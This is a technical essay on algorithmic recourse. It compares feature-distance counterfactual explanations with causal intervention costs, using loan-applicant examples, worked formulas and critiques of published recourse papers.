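Each entry Bᵢⱼ of the matrix B is the direct effect on feature i of one more unit of feature j, and u contains the noise terms. In the loan example, B has a single nonzero entry, the 0.3 that leads from salary to balance. A soft intervention adds a list of amounts a and leaves B and u alone, so the new features x′ satisfy:

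x′ = Bx′ + u + a

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives Δx = BΔx + a, where Δx = x′ − x. Rearranged, with I as the identity matrix:

a = (I − B)Δx

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* derives the same relation in a slightly different notation and also runs it the other way. If no feature is an indirect cause of itself, I − B always has an inverse, and:

Δx = (I − B)⁻¹a = a + Ba + B²a + …

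The first term is the action itself, the second is its effect through one causal link, the third is its effect through two links, and so on up to the longest chain of links.

For the loan applicant, the formula leaves the change in salary as it is and subtracts 30% of that change from the change in balance. If salary rises by $10,000 and balance by $3,000, then a is (10,000, 0). If salary rises by $25,000 and balance stays the same, then a is (25,000, −7,500). The −7,500 is the undone saving, which the formula includes without a special rule.

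Since the matrix B is fixed, the start and end points fully determine the action a, so any norm of a, such as the sum of its absolute values, is also a norm of the feature change Δx. In a linear model with soft interventions, an intervention cost is therefore a feature distance in another metric. Beretta argues that the old distance is no longer valid once features affect one another, and that it is hard to work out which actions lead to a given target. In this setting, if the modeller knows B, a single matrix multiplication gives the action and turns the old distance into the right one.

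The result extends beyond linear models. With additive noise, a soft intervention on a feature has the same effect as a change in its noise term, so a is the difference between the noise terms at the two points. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Manifolds Entailed by Structural Causal Models*, consider measuring the distance between people this way. Two people whose savings differ only because their incomes differ may then be closer than two people whose incomes and savings differ for separate reasons. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that this metric makes sense only if the noise terms are meaningful in themselves. In additive-noise models they may be, because each one is the difference between a feature's value and the value expected from its causes.

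### The link to the Mahalanobis distance

One particular intervention cost equals a distance that researchers already use. Suppose the noise terms are independent, with variances σᵢ², and let D be the diagonal matrix of these variances. Since x = (I − B)⁻¹u, the covariance matrix of the features is:

C = (I − B)⁻¹ D ((I − B)⁻¹)ᵀ

Its inverse is C⁻¹ = (I − B)ᵀ D⁻¹ (I − B). Substituting this into the squared Mahalanobis distance gives:

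Δxᵀ C⁻¹ Δx = aᵀ D⁻¹ a = Σ aᵢ² / σᵢ²

The right-hand side is an intervention cost, which squares each direct change and divides it by the variance of that feature's noise.

In the simulation by Karimi and colleagues, the standard deviation is about $31,600 for salary and $2,500 for the noise in the balance. The $10,000 raise costs (10,000 / 31,600)² = 0.1, and the $5,000 deposit costs (5,000 / 2,500)² = 4. The $25,000 raise with the balance held constant costs 0.6 + 9 = 9.6. Computing the Mahalanobis distance directly from the covariance of salary and balance gives the same three costs.

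The equality is exact, but it doesn't show that dividing by noise variance measures effort well. A feature can vary widely without being easy to change, which is also the weakness of dividing by the MAD.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* gives the cheapest action for any squared cost of this kind. Let gᵢ be the effect of one more unit of feature i on the lender's total, including downstream effects, and let γ be the shortfall. With costs scaled by noise variance, the solution is:

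aᵢ = γ σᵢ² gᵢ / Σ σⱼ² gⱼ²

For the loan applicant, g is 2.5 for salary and 5 for balance, and γ is 25,000. The lowest-cost action combines a $9,756 raise with a $122 deposit. As with the L2 distance, squaring spreads the change over both features.

The applicant ends up with a salary of $84,756 and a balance of $28,049, which is also the nearest accepted point by Mahalanobis distance. A lender could find this point from the covariance alone, but it would need to know what causes what to work out the advice. The same covariance fits a model in which savings drive salary, with each dollar of savings adding about $3.12 to annual salary. Under that model, the lowest-cost way to reach the same point is to save $3,049 and get a raise of $253, and its cost is identical. If salary drives savings instead, an applicant who follows this advice reaches a total of about 215,900, and the lender refuses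 them again.

### What breaks the equality

The link to the Mahalanobis distance depends on several conditions that recourse problems often violate:

- An L1 cost adds absolute changes instead of squares. It is still a distance in the linear model, but the covariance no longer determines it. If each change is divided by the standard deviation of its noise, moving to a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000 costs 0.32 when salary drives savings and 0.39 when savings drive salary. The squared cost is 0.1 in both cases.
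- With hard interventions and changes measured from present values, the cost depends on which features the person acts on as well as on where they end up. The $10,000 raise costs 10,000 or 22,000 at w = 4, depending on whether the balance is on the list. A quantity that takes two values for the same pair of points is not a distance between them.
- If a person cannot act on a feature directly, some points are out of reach. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* gives such features an infinite cost. An applicant who can't make deposits can reach only those points where the balance grows by 30% of the raise. The squared Mahalanobis distance to a $30,000 balance at the old salary is still 4, although no action leads there.
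- A hidden confounder, such as family wealth that raises both pay and savings, makes the noise terms correlated. The Mahalanobis distance then gives a discount for moving features in the direction the confounder usually moves them. If the correlation is 0.5, adding one standard deviation of noise to each of two features has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.33, but the sum of the separate squared costs is 2. The applicant has to make both changes on their own and gets no help from the correlation. Kaddour and colleagues note that the assumption of no hidden confounding can be unrealistic.

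The general picture often holds even when the equality fails. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf plot the feature values a person could reach through small soft interventions on income and savings, in a model where income raises savings. The causal link stretches the region from a circle towards points where income and savings are both higher or both lower. They use these regions to describe uncertainty about a person's features, but the regions also show which points interventions of a given size can reach.

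### Actions that change several features at once

So far, each action has changed one feature directly, but Karimi and colleagues point out that many real actions directly change several. Finding a better-paid job changes both a person's income and their length of employment. Choosing a new site for a rice paddy changes altitude, sunlight and rainfall. Researchers call these fat-hand or non-atomic interventions, and Karimi and colleagues leave them to later work.

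A cost that adds up direct changes feature by feature gives the wrong answer when one action directly changes several features. Suppose the loan applicant finds a job that pays $10,000 more and comes with a $1,000 signing bonus. The bonus goes straight into the bank and is not part of the applicant's usual saving from salary, so it counts as a separate direct change. With a weight of w = 4 on the bank balance, the cost is 10,000 + 4 × 1,000 = 14,000. The same job without the bonus costs 10,000. The bonus therefore raises the measured cost by 40%, although the applicant does nothing extra to get it.

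Length of employment causes the opposite problem. Changing employers resets it to zero, which may lead to another refusal if the lender also rewards years with the same employer. The reset therefore matters for the prediction. But a feature-by-feature sum also counts it as effort, even though it takes the applicant none.

One solution is to add the job to the causal model as a cause of salary, bonus and length of employment. The applicant then intervenes only on the job, and the other three variables change as a result, as in Beretta's example. This requires the modeller to include a variable that the classifier may not use and the lender may never have recorded.

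A modeller can also attach costs to actions instead of features. Let z list how much of each real action the person takes, and let each column of a matrix M give the direct effects of one action on all the features. In the linear model:

a = Mz, so Δx = (I − B)⁻¹Mz

The cost is now a function of z. The new job has one column in M, with entries for salary, bonus and years of employment, and one cost. If there are fewer actions than features, the person can't reach every point. If several actions have the same effects, we can't tell from the end point which one the person took. A raise from the current employer and a weekend job could both bring the applicant to a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000. A model that contains only salary and balance represents both as do(salary = 85,000) and gives them the same cost, even though one may take a single conversation and the other every Saturday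 for a year.

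## How far apart can the two measures be, and in which direction?

The loan applicant needs a $25,000 raise according to feature distance and a $10,000 raise according to intervention cost. The ratio of the two depends only on the lender's weights and the applicant's savings rate, and the same calculation works for any pair of causally linked features.

### A formula for two features

Suppose a classifier accepts anyone whose score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, reaches a threshold, and a person falls short by γ. The weights w₁ and w₂ belong to the classifier, while w without a subscript still stands for the difficulty of saving a dollar relative to earning one. The first feature affects the second with slope β:

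x₂ := βx₁ + U₂

A method based on feature distance treats x₂ as fixed when it considers a change in x₁ alone. Each unit of change then adds w₁ to the score, so the person seems to need a change of:

γ / w₁

But each unit also moves the second feature by β, which adds another βw₂ to the score. The change the person really needs is:

γ / (w₁ + βw₂)

The first figure divided by the second is:

1 + βw₂/w₁

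For the loan applicant, w₁ is 1, w₂ is 5 and β is 0.3, so the ratio is 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the shortfall, so an applicant who is $2,500 short would hear that they need a $2,500 raise when $1,000 would be enough. It does change with the savings rate. The distance-based figure is $25,000 both for someone who saves 10% of any extra pay and for someone who saves half of it, but the first needs a raise of $16,667 and the second needs $7,143.

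If the causal link is nonlinear, β is the average slope over the change. Suppose people spend the first $5,000 of any raise and save 30% of the rest. The applicant then needs a raise of $13,000, which adds $2,400 to their savings. The average slope is 2,400 / 13,000, or about 0.18, and the ratio falls to 1.92.

With more than two features, the ratio for feature i is gᵢ/wᵢ, where gᵢ is the total effect of one more unit of that feature on the score. In the semi-synthetic loan data from *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, one more unit of education adds 0.5 to income, and one more unit of income adds 1.5 to savings, so one more unit of education adds 0.75 to savings. If a lender gave education, income and savings equal weight, the ratio for education would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.25.

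If the lender gave weight only to income and savings, wᵢ would be zero for education and the ratio would be infinite. A method based on feature distance would then never recommend more education, because changing education alone would not change the score. In the causal model, each extra unit of education would still raise the score by 1.25.

### When distance asks for too little

The ratio is above 1 when the downstream effect helps the person and below 1 when it hurts them. If βw₂/w₁ reaches −1, the downstream effect cancels the whole benefit of the change.

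| Value of βw₂/w₁ | Distance-based advice to change the first feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Asks for too large a change | A raise that adds to savings |
| 0 | Asks for the right change | A deposit, which affects nothing else |
| Between −1 and 0 | Asks for too small a change | A raise of which the person spends part |
| −1 | Recommends a change that has no effect | A raise of which the person spends all |
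| Below −1 | Recommends a change in the wrong direction | A raise that increases spending by more than the raise |

An applicant who gets a bigger raise than they needed still gets the loan, although advice that asks for too much may discourage people from trying. If the advice asks for too little, an applicant who follows it does the work and is refused again.

Plečko and colleagues describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, an example that illustrates the last three rows. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and a slope of α, the ratio is 1 − α, so someone who is 0.5 short needs 0.5 / (1 − α) more income.

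| Extra spending per unit of income (α) | Extra income needed | Remaining shortfall after earning 0.5 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.475 |
| 1 | No amount is enough | 0.5 |

The extra income needed rises slowly at first as α increases, then very fast. Mistaking an α of 0.2 for 0.3 changes the calculated amount from 0.625 to 0.71, while mistaking 0.8 for 0.9 doubles it from 2.5 to 5.

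Plečko and colleagues give the correct solution, but the inequality they print before it has the wrong sign on the extra spending. Solving the printed inequality gives 0.5 / (1 + α), which is even less than the 0.5 recommended by an analyst who ignored the causal link.

They also state that no solution exists when α is 1 or more. No raise works in that range, but when α is above 1, the algebra allows a cut in income. With α = 1.5, earning 1 unit less would reduce spending by 1.5 and lift the difference from 0.5 to the required 1. This is poor advice, and it depends on the linear equation's assumption that people cut their spending after a loss of income as readily as they increase it after a raise, which may not be realistic.

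The rice paddy is another case where the downstream effect works against the change. Karimi and colleagues assume that each 100 metres of elevation lowers the temperature by 1°C. Whether moving uphill helps depends on how much warmth affects the predicted yield compared with altitude. Suppose the team wants the increase in predicted yield that 200 metres of altitude would bring at a constant temperature. If a degree of warmth raises the prediction as much as 50 metres of altitude, each 100 metres climbed has the net effect of only 50, and the team has to climb 400 metres. If a degree raises it as much as 100 metres, climbing doesn't change the prediction. If a degree raises it as much as 150 metres, the team has to move downhill.

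Karimi and colleagues give no weights for the yield model, so their example shows that the advice can fail, but not how likely that is. A lender or farm adviser would need the direction and size of the causal effect to know which row of the first table applies.

### How the choice of units changes the result

The comparison so far has covered one feature at a time. An applicant choosing between a raise and a deposit also needs a common scale for comparing them, and that scale determines whether the two measures disagree.

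Under an L1 cost, the applicant loses nothing by following distance-based advice when w is below 2, because the $5,000 deposit is the best action under both measures. When w is between 2 and 5, the measures disagree, and the deposit that distance favors costs w/2 times as much as the $10,000 raise. Above 5, the distance-based advice is a $25,000 raise, which costs 2.5 times as much as the $10,000 raise that would be enough. The ratio from the two-feature formula is therefore an upper limit on what this applicant can lose by following distance-based advice.

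The simulation by Karimi and colleagues gives enough information to calculate w for several scales. The standard deviation is about $31,600 for salary and $2,500 for the noise in the balance. The balance itself has a standard deviation of about $9,800 because it also varies with salary.

| Unit of cost | w | $5,000 deposit, under both measures | $10,000 raise, by intervention cost | Where that raise leads, by distance | $100,000 salary with the old balance, by distance |
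|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 25,000 |
| Standard deviations of each feature | 3.2 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviations of each noise term | 12.6 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 1.52 | 0.79 |

When changes are measured in dollars, the deposit is the smallest change under both measures. In standard deviations, the deposit is a 61% larger intervention than the raise, but the raise leads to a more distant point, so the choice of action depends on which measure is used.

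Scaling by the noise in each equation makes the cost of the deposit more than six times that of the raise. A raise is now the lowest-cost option under both measures, but under distance it must be the full $25,000, because the nearest accepted point is a salary of $100,000 with an unchanged balance. The resulting loss is the largest possible under the formula.

The two statistical scales give such different values for the deposit because salary accounts for about 94% of the variance in balance in the simulation. Dividing by the full standard deviation makes a $5,000 deposit look ordinary, since people's balances often differ by that much. Among people with the same salary, however, a $5,000 difference is two standard deviations. The noise scale makes more sense for someone who wants to increase their balance without a raise, but using it requires knowing the causal equation.

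Recourse researchers have not settled on a scale. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add up changes in standardised features, which corresponds to the middle row of the table. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, count only the features a person acts on, but measure the changes with a Euclidean cost in some experiments and a weighted L1 cost in others. Percentage savings from these papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

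How the two measures disagree also depends on whether costs are L1 or Euclidean. With changes measured in standard deviations, minimizing the L1 intervention cost gives the $10,000 raise alone. Minimizing the Euclidean intervention cost gives a $7,220 raise and a $1,390 deposit, bringing the applicant to a salary of $82,220 and a balance of $28,556. The nearest accepted point by Euclidean distance is almost the same, with a salary of $82,339 and a balance of $28,532.

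In this example, the two measures choose nearly the same target, but the applicant can still do more than necessary to reach it. The nearest point has $3,532 more in the bank than the applicant has now. The applicant's usual saving from the $7,339 raise supplies $2,202 of this, so a deposit of $1,330 is enough. This intervention is only 0.03% larger than the minimum. If the applicant overlooks the saving and deposits the whole $3,532 on top of it, the intervention is 59% larger than the minimum.

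Relative costs also matter in larger models. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* compares recommendations under several sets of costs while keeping the causal graph the same. In one set, changing education, which comes early in the causal chain, has a relative cost of 0.6 and changing savings has a relative cost of 2.2, and the recommended actions concentrate on early features. Swapping these two costs and changing the others in a similar way moves the actions towards later features. Some of the shift may come from the classifier, since the method retrains it on people's responses. Even so, a lender that knew the causal graph perfectly would give different advice depending on the cost it assigned to changing each feature.

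### The German credit demonstration

Karimi and colleagues also compare the two approaches on German credit records, using four features. They assume that gender and age affect the amount of credit, which affects the repayment duration, and they fit these links with linear regression. Gender cannot change and age can only increase. The applicant can choose a different amount of credit, but the duration changes only as a result of the amount. The risk classifier is either a logistic regression or a decision tree, and the cost is the sum of the direct changes, each scaled by the feature's range.

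One applicant is a 32-year-old man who wants 1,938 in credit over 24 months. The distance-based recommendation is to wait until he is 38. The minimal intervention is to wait one year and ask for 800 less, which also shortens the repayment period to 22 months. Karimi and colleagues report that this takes 42% less effort than the distance-based recommendation.

The 42% can be reproduced from the ranges in the dataset, which are 56 years for age and about 18,200 for credit. Waiting six years has a cost of 6/56 = 0.107, while waiting one year and borrowing 800 less has a cost of 1/56 + 800/18,200 = 0.062. The cost function treats a year of waiting as equal to borrowing about 325 less. If a year were equal to a reduction of less than 160, the six-year wait would have the lower cost. This exchange rate depends on the ages of the oldest and youngest borrowers and the sizes of the largest and smallest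 loans in the data, not on the causal model.

Repayment durations in the dataset have a range of 68 months, so the two-month reduction adds about 0.03 to the distance. The minimal intervention therefore leads to a point about 0.09 from the applicant's present features, nearer than the six-year wait even by ordinary distance. The distance-based search could have missed this point only if it kept the duration fixed at 24 months, presumably because the applicant cannot act on it directly. So the 42% does not come simply from leaving the shorter duration out of the measure. A search that allowed the duration to change, and counted that change fully in the distance, would also have rejected the six-year wait.

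Karimi and colleagues then compare recommendations for 50 people whom the classifier rates as risky. On average, the distance-based actions cost 39% ± 24% more than the minimal interventions with logistic regression, and 65% ± 8% more with the decision tree. These averages are relative to the cost of the minimal intervention, while the 42% saving for the individual applicant is relative to the cost of the distance-based action. Measured like the averages, his six-year wait costs about 73% more than the minimal intervention, so he gains more than the average person does with either classifier.

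The variation with logistic regression is surprising given the two-feature formula. Logistic regression accepts people when a weighted sum of their features passes a threshold, and the causal equations are also linear. So with an L1 cost, the percentage increase in cost from following distance-based advice should be the same for every refused person, however far they are from approval. The variation must come from something else, such as rounding age to whole years or a minimum loan amount.

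These averages show that the choice of measure can make a substantial difference on data that resemble a real application. They cannot show that the intervention measure is better, because Karimi and colleagues use it to score both sets of recommendations, and the minimal intervention can never score worse on that measure. A fair comparison would need a separate measure of effort, such as how long people took to carry out each recommendation.

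The same fitted equations determine which interventions succeed. If borrowing 800 less did not actually shorten the repayment duration by two months, the smaller intervention might fail, and the reported reduction in recourse cost would disappear.

The data also have limitations. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of these records, describes 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, with bad loans heavily oversampled. Everyone in the sample received credit, so the 50 "refused" people are past borrowers whom a newly trained classifier rated poorly. Sex cannot be recovered from the records because single men share a code with women who are not single. This undermines the causal model's link between gender and the amount of credit.

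The credit amounts also make cost harder to measure. They are nominally in Deutsche Marks, but according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, an unknown function produced them from the original amounts, preserving only their order. A reduction of 800 on the transformed scale may correspond to quite different sums at different loan sizes. Such a transformation changes costs based on range but not percentile-based costs, which depend only on order.

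### When the measures agree

If changing one feature doesn't affect the others, every β is zero, and the two measures lead to the same advice at the same cost for everyone, as long as they use the same formula and scale. But the features are unlikely to be this independent when a classifier's inputs include salary, savings and debt.

The two measures can agree on how much a person must change one feature even when that change affects other features. The downstream features may have no weight in the classifier, as when a raise leads someone to buy a better car and the lender doesn't look at cars. The downstream effects may also cancel out. Suppose the lender also subtracted three times the applicant's annual spending from the score, and the applicant spent half of any raise. Each extra dollar of salary would add 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 to the score through savings and subtract 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 through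 spending, so the applicant would need a $25,000 raise under both measures.

The two measures can disagree even when the recommended action has no downstream effects. The $5,000 deposit has none, but if w is 3 it costs 15,000, while the $10,000 raise costs 10,000 and would also have succeeded. The measures agree on the deposit only if it still has the lowest cost after the raise's effect on savings is taken into account.

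The two measures nearly agree when βw₂/w₁ is close to zero. At 0.05, distance overstates the required change by 5%, which may matter less than errors in the cost function. But a weak causal link does not always make the ratio this small. This lender multiplies the balance by five, so the two measures would be within 5% of each other only if the applicant saved no more than 1% of any raise.

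## What can a person change, and how do the two measures treat what they cannot?

So far, the loan applicant could change both features the lender looks at. Many classifiers also use features that nobody can change at will, such as age, past defaults or a credit score. Every recourse method needs rules for these features, and the rules can determine whether a person has any recourse at all, which matters more to that person than a difference in cost.

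### Which actions are open to a person?

Ustun and colleagues put such rules into the action set. They call a feature immutable if it can't change for anyone, and conditionally immutable if it can't change for some people, such as those who already have a doctorate.

If people can act on every feature and a linear classifier accepts at least some applicants, everyone has recourse. A single immutable feature can leave some people without it. Suppose a lender asks a series of yes-or-no questions and approves only people who answer yes to all of them. Anyone whose only "no" concerns an immutable feature has no recourse. In one credit audit, Ustun and colleagues traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults.

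These results assume that every feature outside the action keeps its present value. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) question this assumption in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. In their example, a lender looks at income and length of employment and tells an applicant to earn more. Taking a new job would reset the applicant's length of employment, but waiting for a raise at the current one would add to it, so a smaller raise than the lender specified may be enough. To give good advice, the lender has to know which action the applicant will take and what else that action changes.

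Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, explain why it matters that people can carry out the advice. They call recourse a modally robust good, one that delivers its benefits across a range of possible circumstances. In their view, both trust and agency over time, which involves making plans and following them through, depend on it. If this is why recourse is valuable, a set of acceptable features that the person cannot reach is worth little. They are particularly concerned about disadvantaged people, who they suggest, in a passage quoted in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, may need recourse most often and have the least time, energy and money for it. *From Explanation to Recommendation* proposes a related ethical standard, the capability approach, which focuses on what people are actually able to do.

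### Three kinds of feature

When features are independent, a feature changes only if someone acts on it. Karimi and colleagues point out that when features affect one another, a feature that nobody can act on may still change. They distinguish three classes of features, which the two measures treat differently.

| Class | Example | With feature distance | With intervention cost |
|---|---|---|---|
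| Immutable | Race | Stays at its present value | Stays at its present value |
| Mutable but non-actionable | Credit score | Stays at its present value | Cannot be acted on, but moves with its causes |
| Actionable | Bank balance | Changes only if the person changes it | Changes if the person acts on it or on its causes |

Suppose the lender in the loan example also requires a credit score of at least 650. The applicant's score is 640, and each extra $1,000 in the bank raises it by 2 points. A distance method that holds the score at 640 finds no recourse, because no salary or balance can satisfy the new requirement.

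An intervention method finds two ways to get the loan. The first is a $5,000 deposit, which brings the balance to $30,000 and the score to 650, satisfying both conditions. The second is a raise. A $10,000 raise is no longer enough, because the $3,000 it adds to savings increases the score by only 6 points, but a $16,667 raise adds $5,000 to savings and increases the score by the required 10. If saving a dollar is four times as hard as earning one (w = 4), the raise has a cost of 16,667 and the deposit has a cost of 20,000, so the method recommends the raise.

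A distance method could instead let the score change like any other feature. It would then find the point with a $30,000 balance and a score of 650, but it would add the 10-point increase to the distance. An applicant who had enough money and lacked only the points would be told to raise their credit score, but not how to do it.

Freezing a feature doesn't always remove recourse. If the lender combined salary and credit score into a single weighted total, enough extra salary could make up for a low score, and freezing the score would only make recourse look harder. The German borrower's six-year wait is probably an example, because the distance-based search seems to have kept his repayment duration fixed.

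Freezing a feature can also make a plan look better than it is. For example, a method that holds length of employment constant does not account for its reset to zero when a person moves to a better-paid job. An audit based on frozen features can therefore report too many people without recourse if the downstream effects help, or too few if they hurt.

### Must the causes of an immutable feature stay fixed too?

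Karimi and colleagues propose that if a feature is immutable, nobody should be advised to act on its causes, or on the causes of those causes, because doing so could change the feature indirectly. In their example, because race is immutable, birthplace has to be immutable too. Here the rule excludes no possible action, since nobody can change their birthplace.

The rule does more harm with past defaults. Suppose the loan applicant once defaulted because their savings were low, and the lender's model includes whether a person has ever defaulted. The causal graph has arrows from salary to balance and from balance to default. Under the rule, the applicant may not act on either salary or balance, so they have no recourse. But saving more next year can't affect a default that has already happened. The rule fails because the graph uses one variable for both past and future savings. If each year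 had its own variable, the rule would cover only past savings, which the applicant can't change anyway.

Age causes a similar problem. In the credit-card audit by Ustun and colleagues, people can raise their level of education but cannot change their age. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, treat education as a cause of age, because a degree takes years to complete. Under both assumptions, the rule would forbid advising anyone to get a degree. It would be better to let age increase but not decrease, as Karimi and colleagues do in their demonstration.

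In both cases, the rule hides a mistake in the model. If acting on a cause would change a feature, the feature isn't immutable, and if it wouldn't, there is no reason to forbid the action. The rule is more useful for features that can change but that a lender should not try to change, such as marital status. Even then it is very broad, because a higher salary may well affect whether someone marries, and the lender could then never recommend a raise.

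### Conditions on actions, and on their results

Whether a person can act on a feature may depend on other facts. Karimi and colleagues describe four kinds of condition:

- The feature's present value. A person's age can only go up from where it is now.
- The present value of another feature. Someone on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit.
- The feature's own value after the action. A patient may have heart surgery only if continued smoking won't undo the benefit.
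- The value of another feature after the action. A patient may have heart surgery only once medication has brought their blood pressure under control.

A solver can handle these conditions as inequalities. For the visa rule, the inequality is [visa is permanent] ≥ [person applies for credit], where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. This excludes only an application for credit on a temporary visa, which would require 0 ≥ 1.

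Whether an action meets a condition on the resulting feature values depends on how the method handles downstream effects. Suppose a relative will guarantee the loan only if the applicant has $28,000 in the bank. A $10,000 raise meets this condition in the causal model, where it increases the balance from $25,000 to $28,000, but not in a distance method that leaves the balance unchanged.

All four conditions concern feasibility (whether the person can perform the action), not plausibility (whether the resulting features are realistic). The lender's records may include someone just like the applicant except for a higher credit score, which makes that profile plausible, but the applicant still cannot change the score directly. A feasible action can also produce an implausible profile. An applicant who sells a house can deposit $500,000, although very few people on a $75,000 salary have that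 much in the bank.

Mahajan and colleagues argue that statistical checks on the data cannot establish feasibility. Their example is advice to get a master's degree without getting older. Plenty of people of the same age have the degree, so a method that checks only whether a profile is common will not rule this advice out.

### A distance with a penalty for breaking causal links

Mahajan and colleagues propose a solution that lies between the two measures. They keep the search for a nearby accepted point but change how distance works for features that have causes:

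dist(x, x′) = Σ |x′ᵤ − xᵤ| + Σ |x′ᵥ − fᵥ(pa′ᵥ)|

The first sum covers features with no causes in the model and compares each new value with the old one. The second covers all other features and compares each new value with the one predicted from pa′ᵥ, the new values of the feature's causes. A feature that changes only because its causes changed therefore adds little or nothing to the distance.

The formula gives the loan applicant a penalty of 2,500w before they change anything, because their bank balance is $2,500 more than 30% of their salary. The search can reduce this penalty by moving to a point where the balance is closer to 30% of salary. With w = 4, the lowest-cost accepted point is a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $27,000, at a cost of 15,000. A $10,000 raise would actually be enough, but its cost under the formula is 20,000, half of which is the penalty for the applicant's extra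 savings. Karimi and colleagues raise this problem in general terms when they object that the method has no abduction step to preserve what is specific to the person.

In an appendix, Mahajan and colleagues give a second version, which compares the change in a feature with the change its causes would predict. They present the two versions as equivalent when averaged over different people, but the versions can differ for any one person. Under the second version, doing nothing costs 0, the $10,000 raise costs 10,000 and the $5,000 deposit costs 20,000. These equal the intervention costs of additive actions when each change is measured from the value the feature's causes would produce.

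Karimi and colleagues mainly object that the formula penalises acting on any feature that has causes, since doing so moves the feature away from its predicted value. It therefore favours changes to features without causes, which are often age, sex or birthplace. In the appendix version, however, the penalty for a deposit is just the cost of making it, which any measure of effort has to include.

The objection applies more strongly to the weight of the penalty, which Mahajan and colleagues chose mainly by how often the results satisfied the causal constraints, not by how hard the changes would be. If the weight is too high, the method will not recommend deposits even when they are easy, and if it is too low, the search can break causal links whenever that brings it closer to an accepted point.

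Mahajan and colleagues defend the penalty by arguing that people can rarely change a feature independently of its causes. Someone's rent, for example, can't exceed their income. If a person can set a feature independently, they suggest removing the arrows into it and treating it as having no causes. This works for some features, but not for the applicant's bank balance, which depends on both deposits and salary. Removing the arrow from salary means that a raise no longer adds to the balance, and the formula becomes an ordinary feature distance again.

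Karimi and colleagues reply that this version, like other distance methods, returns feature values that may not correspond to a feasible or low-cost action. This is a serious problem when the arrows are removed. If the arrows are kept and the equations are linear, the objection is weaker, because the target determines the additive action that leads to it.

Mahajan and colleagues tested their methods on census records, which they had filtered so that older people tended to have low incomes. They aimed to change a prediction from low income to high income, under the rule that any increase in education had to come with an increase in age. A rival method that looks for realistic profiles satisfied this rule only around 40% of the time. The methods with causal constraints did better, as expected, since they were designed to satisfy it.

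The feasibility score covered only age and education, so suggestions could pass even if they changed a person's race or marital status. One printed example is an unmarried man of 41 whose race is recorded as "Other". The rival method suggests a master's degree at 41, or even at 40. The new methods make him older when he gets the degree, but all their suggestions, which passed, also make him white and married.

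### When a prohibition becomes a price

A method can give a change a very high cost instead of excluding it. Madaan and Bedathur (2026), in *Follow the Herd*, do this in the cost functions they use to evaluate recommendations. For graduate school applications, any change of gender, previous college or grade-point average costs 100, as does any loss of work experience or recommendation letters. Improving an exam score or a personal statement costs 10 per level. Each has four levels, so raising both from the lowest to the highest costs 60, which is less than the cost of any one of the penalized changes.

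The cost function for loan applications is less reliable. It adds 1 for each year of waiting, 1 for a change of lifestyle and 100 for an impossible change in age. As printed, the age condition also applies when age stays the same, so the function adds 100 to advice that someone could follow immediately. The check meant to stop education from falling tests lifestyle instead. The function adds nothing for a change of race or sex, although the paper treats both as immutable and criticises other methods for changing them.

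On the loan data, the new method has an average cost of 1.25, compared with 76.54 for the method of Wachter and colleagues. Much of this gap may come from the age condition. In all five printed examples, the older method leaves the person's age unchanged, which costs 100 under the printed rule, while the new method adds exactly one year, which costs 1.

Even without such errors, an average that mixes effort with penalties is hard to interpret. An average of 76 could mean that everyone faces a difficult task, or that about three-quarters of the recommendations break a rule and the rest are easy. Separately reporting the share of recommendations that break a rule would remove the ambiguity.

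Madaan and Bedathur did not give these cost functions to any of the methods they compared. Their own method learns which changes are common from records of people's past states, and the other methods ran without a list of immutable features. In one example, the density-based path method FACE recommends changes that would turn a woman into a man of a different race. Users of FACE are supposed to rule out such steps first, so the example is weak evidence of how it performs when used properly.

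### Constraints that differ from person to person

A rule that suits most people may not suit a particular applicant. Mahajan and colleagues call a change locally feasible if it also respects the person's own circumstances, such as family ties that make it hard to move to another city. A lender can take these circumstances into account only if it knows about them. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because advice meant to give people more control may require them to reveal details of their health, family or plans to a company that has no duty to act in their interest.

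*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* proposes asking people a few questions before the search begins. They can mark the features they cannot act on, and these become hard constraints. They can also rank or score the remaining features by difficulty, which creates soft constraints that raise the cost of harder changes without ruling them out.

The experiments use a simulated loan dataset in which people can generally act on four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The researchers drew each person's constraints at random, so the results show how such constraints affect a search, not how common they are. They compared two methods that account for downstream effects. An exact search uses the true causal equations and accepts only plausible results, meaning profiles at least as likely as the person's current one. A neural network called iCARMA is faster and favors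 plausible results without requiring them.

The table shows what happened as hard constraints reduced the number of features each person could act on.

| Features each person can act on | Exact search: success rate | Exact search: average cost | iCARMA: success rate | iCARMA: plausible results | iCARMA: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.057 | 99.9% | 89% | 0.069 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.070 | 99.5% | 69% | 0.073 |
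| 2 | 54% | 0.078 | 99.1% | 48% | 0.090 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.077 | 84% | 26% | 0.076 |

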